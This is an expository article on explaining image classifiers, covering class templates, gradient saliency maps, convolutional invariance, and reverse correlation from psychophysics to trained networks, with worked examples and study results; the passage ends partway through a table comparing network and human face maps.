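# Interpreting image classifiers by input sensitivity, and how built-in invariances limit it

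## Image classifiers and what it means to explain them

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples rather than by a programmer. The rule that separates cats from dogs is spread over millions of these weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about it by reading them. One way to study the classifier instead is to change the image, record how the output changes, and infer what the classifier responds to.

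People want explanations of image classifiers for several reasons. One is that a classifier can give right answers for a wrong reason. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture, describe a well-known case in which a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from dogs instead distinguished pictures with snow from pictures without it. Testing its accuracy would not reveal this if snow appeared behind the same animals in the test photographs. Another reason is accountability. Katanforoosh, in *What's Going On Inside My Model*, a Stanford lecture, points to hospitals, banks and insurers, where someone has to answer for a decision that a network recommended. Some of the interest is also scientific. The design of these networks is based partly on experiments on the visual system of cats and monkeys, and D2L's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of an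 online textbook, mentions parallels between the deeper layers of trained networks and the higher stages of primate vision.

### Pixels, class scores and templates

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high consists of 800 × 600 × 3 integers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, as Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) explains. A classifier takes the whole list, x, computes a number for each class, called the class score f(x), and picks the class with the highest score. A typical network for ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, takes in 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers and outputs 1,000 scores.

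The simplest classifier is linear. It has one weight per pixel for each class, multiplies each pixel by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, so that f(x) = w·x + b. The Stanford lecture works this through for a tiny grey image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2:

| Class | Weights w | Constant b | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
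| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The cat score, for instance, is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8. "Dog" wins. (The lecture slide has 61.95 for the ship, which leaves out the constant.)

Since w has one entry per pixel, we can display it as a picture, light where brightness raises the score and dark where brightness lowers it. This picture is the template of the class. Apart from the constant, it is the whole rule, so it is about as complete an explanation as anyone could ask for. But the rule is crude because each class gets only one template, however varied its members look. Johnson (2022), in a University of Michigan lecture, shows a learned horse template with two heads, presumably because the horses in the training photographs faced both ways.

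Many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "cat" can rise because the cat score rose or because the dog score fell. Because changing an image can have both effects at once, work on explanation often uses the score from before the softmax.

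### The gradient

The gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w, so it is the same for every image. In the example, adding 1 to the second pixel always lowers the cat score by 0.5. The score's sensitivity to a pixel differs from that pixel's contribution to the score. The cat score is most sensitive to the fourth pixel, which has a weight of 2.0, but that pixel is nearly black and adds only 4 to the score, whereas the second pixel subtracts 115.5.

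In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to carry the idea of a template over to such networks. Close to a given image x₀, the class score behaves almost like a linear function:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g·(x − x₀),

where g is the gradient at x₀. So g does the work of w, though only in the neighbourhood of x₀, a restriction that *Deep Learning Image Recognition for Non-images* (2021) spells out when it applies the method. The whole gradient comes out of a single backward pass through the network, which makes it cheap even for 150,528 pixel values.

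The gradient describes a function only near a given input, and it doesn't show how far that neighbourhood extends. D2L's *Pooling* applies a function that returns the largest of four numbers, a common component of image networks, to 0, 1, 3 and 4. The output is 4, and the gradient is 1 for the last number and 0 for the rest. Raising the 3 to 3.5 leaves the output unchanged, as the gradient predicts. Raising it to 6 changes the output to 6, although the gradient predicts no change.

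### Convolutional networks

A layer connecting every pixel of a 1000 × 1000 grey image to every point of an equally large output would need 10¹² weights. D2L's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the convolutional layer, which needs far fewer, from two constraints. The first is that the layer must treat a patch the same way wherever it appears, so all positions share one set of weights and the count falls to about four million. The second is that each output may depend only on nearby pixels, which leaves at most a few hundred weights and often just nine.

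The result is a convolutional layer. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, just as a linear classifier does with its template. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values where the local patch resembles the filter. Real layers have many filters, each with its own feature map. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 positions on a colour image needs 1,792 weights and constants, whatever the size of the image.

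Each further layer applies filters to the feature maps of the layer before. A nonlinear step between layers, usually one that sets negative values to zero, keeps the whole stack from reducing to one linear function. Deeper filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns and draw on larger areas of the image. In a network that Katanforoosh discusses, early filters respond to edges, while a unit in the third layer depends on a region of roughly 80 × 80 pixels in a 256 × 256 image and may respond to something like a face.

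To classify an image, the network condenses its feature maps by pooling, which replaces each window of a map with its maximum or average. Global pooling does this over the entire map, so each map becomes one number that measures how strongly its pattern occurs in the image. A final linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. Like the simple classifier, this layer has one template per class, but the template's entries weight learned patterns instead of pixels. Many modern convolutional networks end this way. Older ones such as AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough on ImageNet, end in layers with separate weights for each location.

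### Equivariance and invariance

Two properties of these layers are important for explanation. Let T stand for a shift of the image by some fixed distance. An operation h is translation equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same distance, so that h(Tx) = T h(x). A function f is translation invariant if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged, so that f(Tx) = f(x). Convolution is equivariant because it applies the same filter at every position, while a class score computed after global pooling is invariant.

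A single row of eight pixels is enough to show how one leads to the other. The filter is (1, 1), which adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour, and the pattern is two bright pixels side by side.

| | Pattern on the left | Pattern three pixels further right |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Feature map | 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 0 |
| Global maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Global average | 4/7 | 4/7 |
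| Score under the fixed template 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the pattern shifts, the feature map shifts with it, but the map's maximum and average do not change. In general, if h is equivariant and a pooling step p ignores the order of the positions, then p(h(Tx)) = p(T h(x)) = p(h(x)). The last line of the table shows an ordinary linear classifier for contrast, whose template matches the pattern in one position but not after a shift of three pixels.

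Translation invariance is usually desirable, since a cat in the corner of the frame is still a cat, but it discards information about position. In one D2L exercise, an image contains a digit in one of nine cells, and the task is to name the cell. A classifier that averages each feature map over all positions cannot do this. In practice the invariance is only approximate, because image borders and coarse sampling preserve some positional information. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed this for borders. Even approximate invariance is a problem for any method that looks for one pixel template per class, such as reverse correlation, which feeds a system random noise and averages the noise according to the system's responses.

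### Vision transformers

Not every classifier has the property built in. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and puts one extra vector in front to collect information for the final classification. Layers of self-attention then update every vector with a weighted average over all of them, and the network computes the weights afresh for each image from how well the vectors match. Two distant patches can therefore affect each other within one layer, whereas a convolutional network would need several. Without the position codes, the order of the patches would not matter, because shuffling them would only shuffle the outputs, as MIT's textbook chapter *Transformers* explains.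 The codes restore the layout, but with them nothing in the architecture forces the score to stay the same when an object moves. The network has to learn any such tolerance from examples, which requires a lot of data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, the paper's models fell a few percentage points short of comparable convolutional networks; with 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or beat them. The MIT chapter calls transformers the dominant architecture in computer vision, though convolutional networks remain in wide use.

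### One decision or the whole classifier

A local explanation of a classifier accounts for its decision on one image, such as why a particular photograph got a high score for "wolf". A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all images, such as what generally raises the score for "wolf". The distinction hardly matters for a linear classifier, which uses the same template for every decision, but it does matter for a deep network.

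Simonyan and colleagues offered a method for each task, both based on the same gradient. For the local task, they computed the gradient at the given image and displayed its size at every pixel as a sensitivity map, also known as a saliency map. For the global task, they used the gradient to change an artificial image step by step, raising the class score until the image showed what the network had learned to associate with the class. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) divides the field the same way, into methods that show how a network represents a class and methods that find the regions that matter in a particular image.

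A second distinction is between where in an image the important features occur and what they represent. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) draw it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Local maps show only where the features occur. Global methods show what patterns a network has learned in general, but not which of them decided a particular prediction. Their own method tries to show both where and what for a single prediction, so the question of what features represent also applies to local explanations.

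A sensitivity map can show where a classifier is sensitive without showing what it responds to there. Suppose the map for the wolf classifier highlights the ground behind the animal. This is useful because it points away from the animal, but the word "snow" comes from the person looking at the map. The network might respond to whiteness, a smooth texture or the absence of grass, and the map would look much the same in each case. Common descriptions of these maps obscure what they show. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, defines a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction, then describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at". The definition is exact but doesn't fully support that description, because a pixel's value can matter greatly to the score while a small change in it barely matters, as with the dominant second pixel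 and the near-black fourth in the cat example.

Invariance also affects the two questions differently. The pooled filter in the table above responds to two bright pixels side by side whatever the input row, but the position of those pixels depends on the row. For a classifier that ignores position, "what?" can therefore be answered for the classifier as a whole, while "where?" can be answered only for a particular image.

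## How reverse correlation recovers a template from noise

Reverse correlation estimates a template from responses to random noise. Psychologists and neurophysiologists developed it because they couldn't display the template of a person or an animal directly, as one can with the weights of a linear classifier. The same procedure works on an image classifier without access to its weights or gradient.

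### Hearing, nerve cells and faces

The psychological branch began in 1965 with a graduate student's hearing experiment, which Ahumada (2001) recounts in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*. Listeners reported whether a faint tone was present in noise, and the student taped the sounds to find out how those that drew a "yes" differed from the rest. At first the tones were too faint to show up in the digitised recordings. The student then narrowed the noise band, averaged the ratings from repeated playings of the same tape, and reduced each sound to the energy that passed through a filter tuned to the tone. The output of very narrow filters matched the ratings best on trials with a tone, but wider filters did better on trials without one, a pattern that no single linear filter would produce. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell switched to computer-generated sounds, whose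 frequency components they knew exactly, and estimated a weight for each component by regression. Some weights were negative, so energy at those frequencies made listeners less inclined to report a tone.

Neurophysiologists do much the same with single nerve cells, which respond in brief electrical pulses called spikes. The spike-triggered average is the mean of the stimuli that came just before a spike:

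STA = (1/n) Σ zₖ, summed over the n spikes.

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), which applies the technique to artificial networks, describes this average as an estimate of the cell's linear receptive field. This field is the cell's template, the pattern of light and dark that drives it most.

Ahumada's first visual classification images came from a 1996 study of vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two line segments are level. The left segment stayed fixed, and the right one was either level with it or one pixel higher. Ahumada served as the observer and judged 1,600 noisy displays. An ideal observer would use only the right side, where the change occurs. Ahumada's classification image had weights on both sides and was blurrier than the optics of the eye would explain, presumably because the observer was unsure exactly where the lines were.

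In *Making the ineffable explicit* (2004), Mangini and Biederman studied judgements that people make effortlessly but cannot put into words. Their observers sorted faces in heavy noise into male and female, happy and unhappy, or Tom Cruise and John Travolta. Social psychologists then used the method to picture stereotypes. In *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (2019), Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues cite an experiment by Dotsch and others on what Dutch participants thought a typical Moroccan face looked like. The images from the more prejudiced participants contained more features associated with criminality.

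### The procedure

In the experiment, an observer has to tell apart two images, s₀ and s₁, such as a level line and an offset line.

1. On each trial the experimenter picks s₀ or s₁, adds a fresh pattern of white noise z, and shows the sum. The noise must be strong enough to cause frequent errors.
2. The observer answers R = 0 or R = 1.
3. The experimenter sorts the noise patterns, without the images, into four groups by image and answer, and averages each group pixel by pixel. Call the averages a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁, with the image first and the answer second.
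4. The classification image is C = (a₀₁ − a₀₀) + (a₁₁ − a₁₀).

Each bracket compares trials with the same image, so the different answers must come from the noise or from something that varied inside the observer. The method depends on the observer's mistakes. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes the aim as finding a decision function that makes the same mistakes as the observer, since such a function must weight the pixels in a similar way.

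If every trial uses the same base image, or no image at all, the formula reduces to

C = (average noise on "yes" trials) − (average noise on "no" trials).

Gosselin and Schyns showed observers pure noise and asked whether an expected object was present. Correlating the noise with the answers produced the shape of that object. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* describes this result and adapts the idea to imagined faces.

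Most face studies use one base face and show two versions side by side, one with a noise pattern z added and one with its negative, −z. The participant picks the face that better fits a description, such as "more female", and the experimenter averages the chosen patterns. Using opposite patterns makes the two faces as different as possible. It also keeps the participant's general tendency to say "yes" out of the data, because a linear observer picks z whenever w·z is positive and has no threshold to set.

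When the response is a number instead of a choice, as with a class score, each pattern counts in proportion to it:

C = (1/N) Σ (f(zₖ) − f̄) zₖ,

where N is the number of trials and f̄ the average response. With answers coded as 1 and 0, this gives the same picture as the "yes" minus "no" formula, up to a constant factor.

### Why the average resembles the template

Suppose an observer answers "yes" whenever w·z exceeds some threshold. Any noise pattern z is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w, and only the part along w affects the answer. In Gaussian white noise, where each pixel value comes from the same bell curve, these two parts are independent. The perpendicular part therefore averages to zero on both "yes" and "no" trials, so the average noise pattern for either answer is a multiple of w.

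Ahumada works out the multiple. Let the noise have variance 1 and w have length 1, let p be the proportion of "yes" answers, and let φ(t) be the height of the standard bell curve at the point t that leaves a proportion p above it. Then

average noise on "yes" trials ≈ α (φ(t)/p) w,
average noise on "no" trials ≈ −α (φ(t)/(1 − p)) w.

The factor α accounts for people giving different answers to the same image at different times. Its square is the share of the variation in the observer's decisions that comes from the displayed noise, and the rest comes from noise inside the observer. Internal noise therefore scales down the classification image without distorting it.

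These formulas also explain why Ahumada and Beard got clearer averages from error trials than from correct ones in their early images. If an observer is right 75% of the time, the average noise is 1.27αw on error trials and 0.42αw, with the opposite sign, on correct ones. The error average is three times as strong but √3 times as grainy, because it uses a third as many trials, so it is clearer by a factor of about 1.7.

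The same arithmetic can mislead structural biologists, who use software to search noisy microscope images for patches that match a template of a molecule and then average those patches. *Structure from Noise* (2025) tested this on images of pure white noise, and the selected patches averaged to a close copy of the template. A biologist could mistake this average for a molecule, whereas in reverse correlation the template is what the experimenter wants to find.

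Ahumada shows that the best possible linear observer for telling two signals apart uses a template w proportional to their difference, s₁ − s₀. The classification image of a perfect judge of "female versus male" would therefore show how the two faces differ and leave out the features they share. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* accordingly warns that classification images do not necessarily reveal a category's prototype, though they do indicate which features people use.

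### Nonlinear systems and Stein's lemma

A deep network has no single w, but the average still has a definite meaning. For Gaussian white noise with variance σ² and any smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

E[f(z) z] = σ² E[∇f(z)],

where E stands for the average over all noise patterns and ∇f for the gradient. This is Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. The proof takes one step of integration by parts. If q(z) is the Gaussian density, its gradient is −z q(z)/σ², so z q(z) = −σ² ∇q(z). Therefore

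∫ f(z) z q(z) dz = −σ² ∫ f(z) ∇q(z) dz = σ² ∫ ∇f(z) q(z) dz.

Reverse correlation on a class score thus estimates the average gradient over noise images without computing any gradients. For a linear classifier, that average is w. If the noise is added to a photograph x₀, the result is the average gradient near x₀, which SmoothGrad, a method for making sensitivity maps, computes directly. Yes/no decisions jump instead of changing smoothly, but a slightly different form of the lemma still covers them. The average is then σ² times the gradient, with respect to x₀, of the probability of "yes" under the added noise.

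An average gradient can be uninformative or even zero. Suppose a system's response to a noise pattern z is (w·z)², so a pattern and its negative produce the same response. The gradient is 2(w·z)w, which points along w for half the noise patterns and against w for the other half. These gradients cancel, so their average is zero however strongly the system responds to w.

The result also depends on the noise distribution. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* states the usual condition that the spike-triggered average is an unbiased estimate of the receptive field only if the stimulus distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning all patterns of the same overall strength are equally likely. Spherical symmetry is enough for a system with a single template followed by any nonlinear response, because the noise components perpendicular to the template average to zero. Stein's lemma for an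 arbitrary f requires Gaussian noise. White noise with uniformly distributed pixel values, for example, is not spherically symmetric, though the error is small if the template spreads its weight over many pixels.

Natural photographs violate the condition badly, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and their dependence is not Gaussian. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows that this invalidates reverse correlation unless the chance of a spike rises linearly with w·x. In the paper's simulations of a visual cell with a threshold, the method worked on natural images when the cell's internal noise was about six times as large as the variation in the signal, because that much noise made the chance of a spike rise nearly linearly. At lower noise, the threshold mattered again.

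Finally, the observer has to apply the same template on every trial. If the observer changes strategy halfway through, the classification image will be a mixture of two templates, and there will be no way to tell from the image.

### How many trials it takes

The cost follows from the formulas above. Consider an observer with no internal noise who answers "yes" half the time, and a template whose d weights all have the same size, 1/√d, though not the same sign. With p = 0.5, the two averages are 0.8w and −0.8w, so each pixel of C has an expected size of 1.6/√d. Each average covers N/2 random patterns, which leaves a standard error of 2/√N in the difference. Dividing one by the other gives

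signal-to-noise ratio per pixel ≈ 0.8 √(N/d).

A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in many small experiments, has d = 784. With 10,000 trials the ratio is about 2.85, and the estimate correlates at 0.94 with the true template. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 192 times as many values, so it needs 192 times as many trials for the same quality, or about 1.9 million. A network can process that many images, but a human observer can't.

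Internal noise and lopsided answers both increase the number of trials needed. If internal noise accounts for half the variation in an observer's decisions, the number doubles. Ahumada describes how to measure internal noise by presenting the same noise pattern twice and counting how often the answers agree. An observer who says "yes" to only 1% of the patterns needs about nine times as many trials as one who says it to half of them, which is one reason to add a base image that brings the answers close to an even split.

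Recording a graded score instead of a yes/no answer modestly reduces the number of trials needed. For a linear score the ratio becomes √(N/d), so about 1.2 million trials would be enough for the colour image. Random noise is inefficient when a linear score can be read exactly, because changing one pixel at a time would recover all 150,528 weights without error in 150,529 evaluations. Reverse correlation is worth using when only the decision is available, when the same image can get different responses, or when changing a single pixel would never change the answer.

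### Structured noise

Images in face studies often measure 512 × 512 pixels, or 262,144 values. *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* collected 400 judgements per participant at this size, and Brinkman and colleagues collected 1,000. With white noise, even 1,000 trials would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 per pixel, and the classification image would look like static. Face researchers can use so few trials because their noise is not white.

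Some studies build each noise pattern from a limited set of components, usually sinusoids (smooth light and dark stripes) of several widths and orientations. Other studies use Gabor patterns, which are patches of stripes that fade out at the edges and resemble the stimuli that cells in the early visual cortex respond to most strongly. Only the strength of each component is random, so d in the formula becomes the number of components. Suppose a design divides the image into 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 squares and fills every square with stripes at six orientations and two phases. It then has 341 × 12 = 4,092 random strengths instead of 262,144 pixel values, which cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of 64. A single observer's estimate after 1,000 trials would correlate at about 0.37 with the true template. Averaging over 33 people who shared one template, the size of one group in Brinkman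 and colleagues' laboratory sample, would raise this to 0.91. The estimates improve further if the template uses only a few of the components.

The saving depends on the assumption that the noise components can form the observer's template. A classification image is a sum of noise patterns, so it can contain only what those components can form. If the observer relies on a line thinner than the finest stripes, the line will not appear, and nothing in the image will show that it is missing. Broad stripes also produce smooth, face-like shading even when the observer's choices are random, whereas an average of white noise still looks like noise.

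Structured noise also distorts the parts of the template it does recover. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, the average of the selected patches for a linear observer is proportional to Σw instead of the template w. *Structure from Noise* confirmed this in simulations with correlated Gaussian noise. Multiplying the average by the inverse of Σ corrects the distortion, and *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* points out that this correction is equivalent to ordinary least-squares regression. It cannot restore components that the noise lacked, and for components that were weak in the noise, it magnifies the sampling error along with the signal.

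Choosing the components well takes prior knowledge of the system. White noise usually drives cells in the auditory cortex poorly, but *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* reports that restricting the noise to the range of modulations relevant to the cells helps somewhat. In face studies, the base image also has to fit the noise. Researchers adjusted the standard base face to match the low-level properties of the sinusoids, because otherwise the noise would not meaningfully change its appearance.

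### Spike-triggered covariance

A system that responds equally to a pattern and its negative has a spike-triggered average of zero, but the noise that precedes its spikes varies more along w than the noise as a whole, because both strongly positive and strongly negative values of w·z produce spikes. Spike-triggered covariance detects such changes in variance. The experimenter computes the covariance matrix of the noise patterns that preceded spikes, subtracts the covariance matrix of all the noise, and finds the eigenvectors of the difference, which are the directions in which the variance has changed most. Noise along a direction of increased variance excites the system whatever its sign, and noise along a direction of decreased variance suppresses it.

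For a cell whose chance of firing is proportional to (w·z)², the variance along w among the patterns that cause spikes is 3σ², against σ² in every other direction. The leading eigenvector is therefore w, though its sign remains undetermined. A second-order version of Stein's lemma covers the general case:

E[f(z)(zzᵀ − σ²I)] = σ⁴ E[∇²f(z)],

where zzᵀ is the table of products of all pairs of pixel values, I is the identity matrix and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. So while the spike-triggered average measures the average slope of the response, the covariance measures its average curvature.

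When the analysis finds several eigenvectors, they identify a set of patterns that jointly drive the response. Any mixture of those patterns describes the same set, so the individual eigenvectors need not correspond to separate parts of the system. The method also requires estimating a large covariance matrix, with 307,720 distinct entries for 784 pixels and 11.3 billion for a 224 × 224 colour image. With fewer spikes than pixels, some directions show no variance purely by chance. *Classification images*, a review of the psychological literature, lists second-order kernels and principal component analysis, which rest on the same idea, among the tools for studying nonlinear vision.

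### Testing for a signal

Reverse correlation always produces an image, even from someone who pressed the keys at random. This is easy to overlook in face studies because the standard software stretches the average noise to match the range of brightness in the base face, then adds it to that face. A weak or meaningless average therefore ends up with as much contrast as a strong one, and the result looks like a person either way.

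Researchers have usually checked the images by showing them to independent raters, who can be misled just as the researchers can. Cone (2020) found too many false positives in studies where one group produces the images and another rates them (*Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*). Two group images will differ a little by chance, and with enough raters even a chance difference becomes statistically significant.

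Statistical tests on single pixels or clusters of pixels can locate a signal, but the researcher must first decide how much to smooth the image and, for clusters, where to set a threshold. Brinkman and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, infoVal, based on the length of the classification image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Consistent choices select similar noise patterns, which add up, whereas random choices select patterns that largely cancel. To find out how long an image would be by chance, they simulated 10,000 participants who chose at random among the same stimuli, and computed

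infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the simulated lengths. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation, so a value above 1.96 should occur by chance in roughly 5% of cases or fewer.

Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in a published comment, objected that the original code left out the constant and measured length incorrectly. In an erratum to that comment, Schmitz, Rougier and colleagues, by then including Brinkman and Dotsch, withdrew the first objection, since the software already applied the constant, and found that the second made little difference. Their corrected simulation had participants choose the brighter of two patterns over 1,000 trials, with a varying share of random answers:

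| Random answers | Images with infoVal above 1.96 |
|---|---|
| 50% or fewer | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.0% |
| 75% | 55.5% |
| 87.5% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 4.1% |

More trials help only as long as people keep paying attention. In simulations by Brinkman and colleagues with a signal in the middle quarter of the image, 300 trials with half the answers random revealed the signal almost every time, while 500 trials with three quarters of the answers random revealed it 74% of the time.

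Real participants were often inconsistent. Brinkman and colleagues had 62 students in a laboratory and 89 people online choose the more male or more female face in 1,000 pairs, which took about half an hour. Only 68% of the laboratory participants and 54% of those online produced an image with an infoVal above 1.96. The group averages were much more consistent, and the laboratory and online versions correlated at 0.84 for the male face and 0.87 for the female face. Of the online participants, 67 repeated the task a few days later, and infoVal accounted for 63% of the variation in how closely their two images agreed. It accounted for only 36% of the variation in how masculine or feminine other people found the images. A high infoVal is good evidence that someone followed a rule, but the rule need not be the one the experimenter asked about. For example, the simulated participants in the table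 above scored high by picking the brighter pattern.

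## What reverse correlation has shown about trained networks

Running enough trials is rarely a problem with trained networks, because one graphics processor can classify a million small noise images in about two minutes and the networks have no internal noise to weaken the average. It is harder to determine how much a single averaged image can reveal about a nonlinear classifier.

### Handwritten digits

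In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then fed it a million images of pure white noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and a resemblance to the digits began to appear after about 10,000 images. Given the ten averages as input, the network labelled them all as expected except the average for 8, which it classified as a 2.

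Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages contained by using them as the ten templates of a linear classifier and running it on the test digits. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities. The logistic regression itself classified 92.46% of the test digits correctly. For comparison, they also used the mean training image of each digit and the logistic regression's weights as templates.

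| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training images | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |
| Chance | 10% |

The noise averages from logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many correctly as the readable ones. Borji and Lin took the readable maps as a hint that convolutional networks extract features in the way human vision does. The linear classifier is a reason for doubt, because it is the one case in which theory says what the averages must contain. If class k has the template wₖ and the noise is Gaussian, Stein's lemma gives

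average noise labelled k ∝ Σⱼ cₖⱼ (wₖ − wⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other classes and cₖⱼ grows with the amount of noise that falls near the border between k and j. Each average is therefore the template of its class minus a blend of the rival templates. If it looks like static, so do the differences between the templates. A person choosing between the two sets of maps by eye would have preferred the less informative one. The mean training images are a more extreme case, since they look like digits and say nothing about any classifier.

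The percentages don't measure faithfulness either. A template can capture nearly all of a linear rule but only part of a nonlinear one, so the convolutional network's maps scored low partly because any template would miss some of what the network does. Even the logistic regression's exact weights, used as templates, were less accurate than the full model, presumably because the test left out the constant for each class.

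The network also labeled the noise very unevenly, classifying most of it as 8. Two other types of network never classified any as 1, so they produced no map for that digit. In a related run on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, 484,047 of a million noise images were classified as bags and only three as sandals, so the sandal map is an average of three noise patterns and almost pure sampling error.

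In the most convincing digit experiment, Borji and Lin knew what the method should find because they had planted it. They put a small x in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those images as ones. The trained network then misclassified zeros that carried the mark, and the noise averages showed a strong response in that corner. The method also revealed a c-shaped mark on eights labelled as nines and an H on photographs of birds labelled as cats. For the digits, the average gradient over the training images also showed the mark, but more faintly. The marks always occupied the same place, which suits a method that recovers one fixed template.

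In a second check, averaging noise according to the responses of single first-layer units reproduced their learned filters, as the theory predicts for a unit with a single template.

### Colour photographs

Reverse correlation gave less recognisable images for photographs than for digits. Borji and Lin fed a million colour noise images of 32 × 32 pixels to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The average noise image for each class did not resemble the class. Used as templates, these averages classified 23.71% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 28.69% for the mean training images. This gap of about five percentage points was much smaller than the 37-point gap for digits, even though the digit maps were readable. Borji and Lin suspected that the digit maps were readable because digits are better aligned than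 objects in photographs. Both networks kept a coarse 4 × 4 grid of positions up to their final layers, so neither ignored position completely.

For ImageNet, Borji and Lin used pretrained networks and tested the resulting templates on 50,000 photographs. The templates from ResNet-152 did best, classifying 90 photographs correctly (0.18%), compared with 50 (0.1%) expected by chance. A million noise images produced only 436 of the 1,000 labels. Two other networks, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, gave every noise image the same label, so their labels could not be correlated with the noise.

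This was a weak test of reverse correlation on large networks. To save computing time, Borji and Lin used 32 × 32 pixel images on networks trained at 224 × 224, and built the noise from patterns in CIFAR-10. They expected more samples and full-sized images to help. Recording class scores instead of labels would also produce a map for every class, because the score for "goldfish" varies between noise images even if the network never labels one "goldfish".

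### Noise built from images

Borji and Lin also tried to make the noise more efficient. They described all 60,000 training digits by the strengths of 960 Gabor patterns, found 250 combinations of strengths that accounted for 96.1% of the variation, and mixed those combinations at random. The new averages looked more like digits and classified 35.5% of the test set correctly, up from 25.8%. The same approach reached 41.21% on clothing but only 21.67% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than with white noise. They also drew noise from two briefly trained image generators whose output contained faint digits, and about 100 images were then enough for a recognisable map.

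Some of that improvement came from the noise, because structured noise exaggerates its own most common patterns in the map. If the noise consisted of real digits, the average of everything labelled 3 would be close to the mean handwritten 3 for any accurate classifier, whatever rule it used. As the noise gets closer to the training images, the maps look better but depend less on the classifier.

Recent work on human vision has found the same trade-off. *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2025) describes noise built to match the mix of coarse and fine detail in the task images. Simulated observers produced interpretable maps within 1,000 trials, but the choice of noise affected which features the maps emphasised. *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026)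 reports a similar reduction in trials with people who judged the orientation of rectangles. Fewer than 1,000 trials with the matched noise gave interpretable maps, while 3,750 trials with white noise did not.

### Comparing networks with people

Reverse correlation can be applied in the same way to a person and a network, so it can show whether the two use similar information. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, made this comparison for judging whether a face is male or female. They started with VGG-Face, a convolutional network trained to identify more than 2,600 individuals. They replaced its final layer and trained the new layer on 21,458 photographs of 52 people. The modified network was 98.6% accurate on faces of people it had not seen.

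Song and colleagues started with an average face halfway between male and female, which VGG-Face gave a 54% probability of being female. They added 20,000 noise patterns made from 4,092 sinusoidal components, as in the face studies described earlier. VGG-Face classified 58.7% of the noisy faces as male. Sixteen students judged 1,000 noisy faces each, and their combined map had a correlation of 0.73 with the network's.

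The researchers gave the same new task to AlexNet, which had learned to classify objects. It reached 89.3% accuracy, but its map correlated with the human one at −0.04. The gap depended strongly on the scale of the detail:

| Cycles across the image | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
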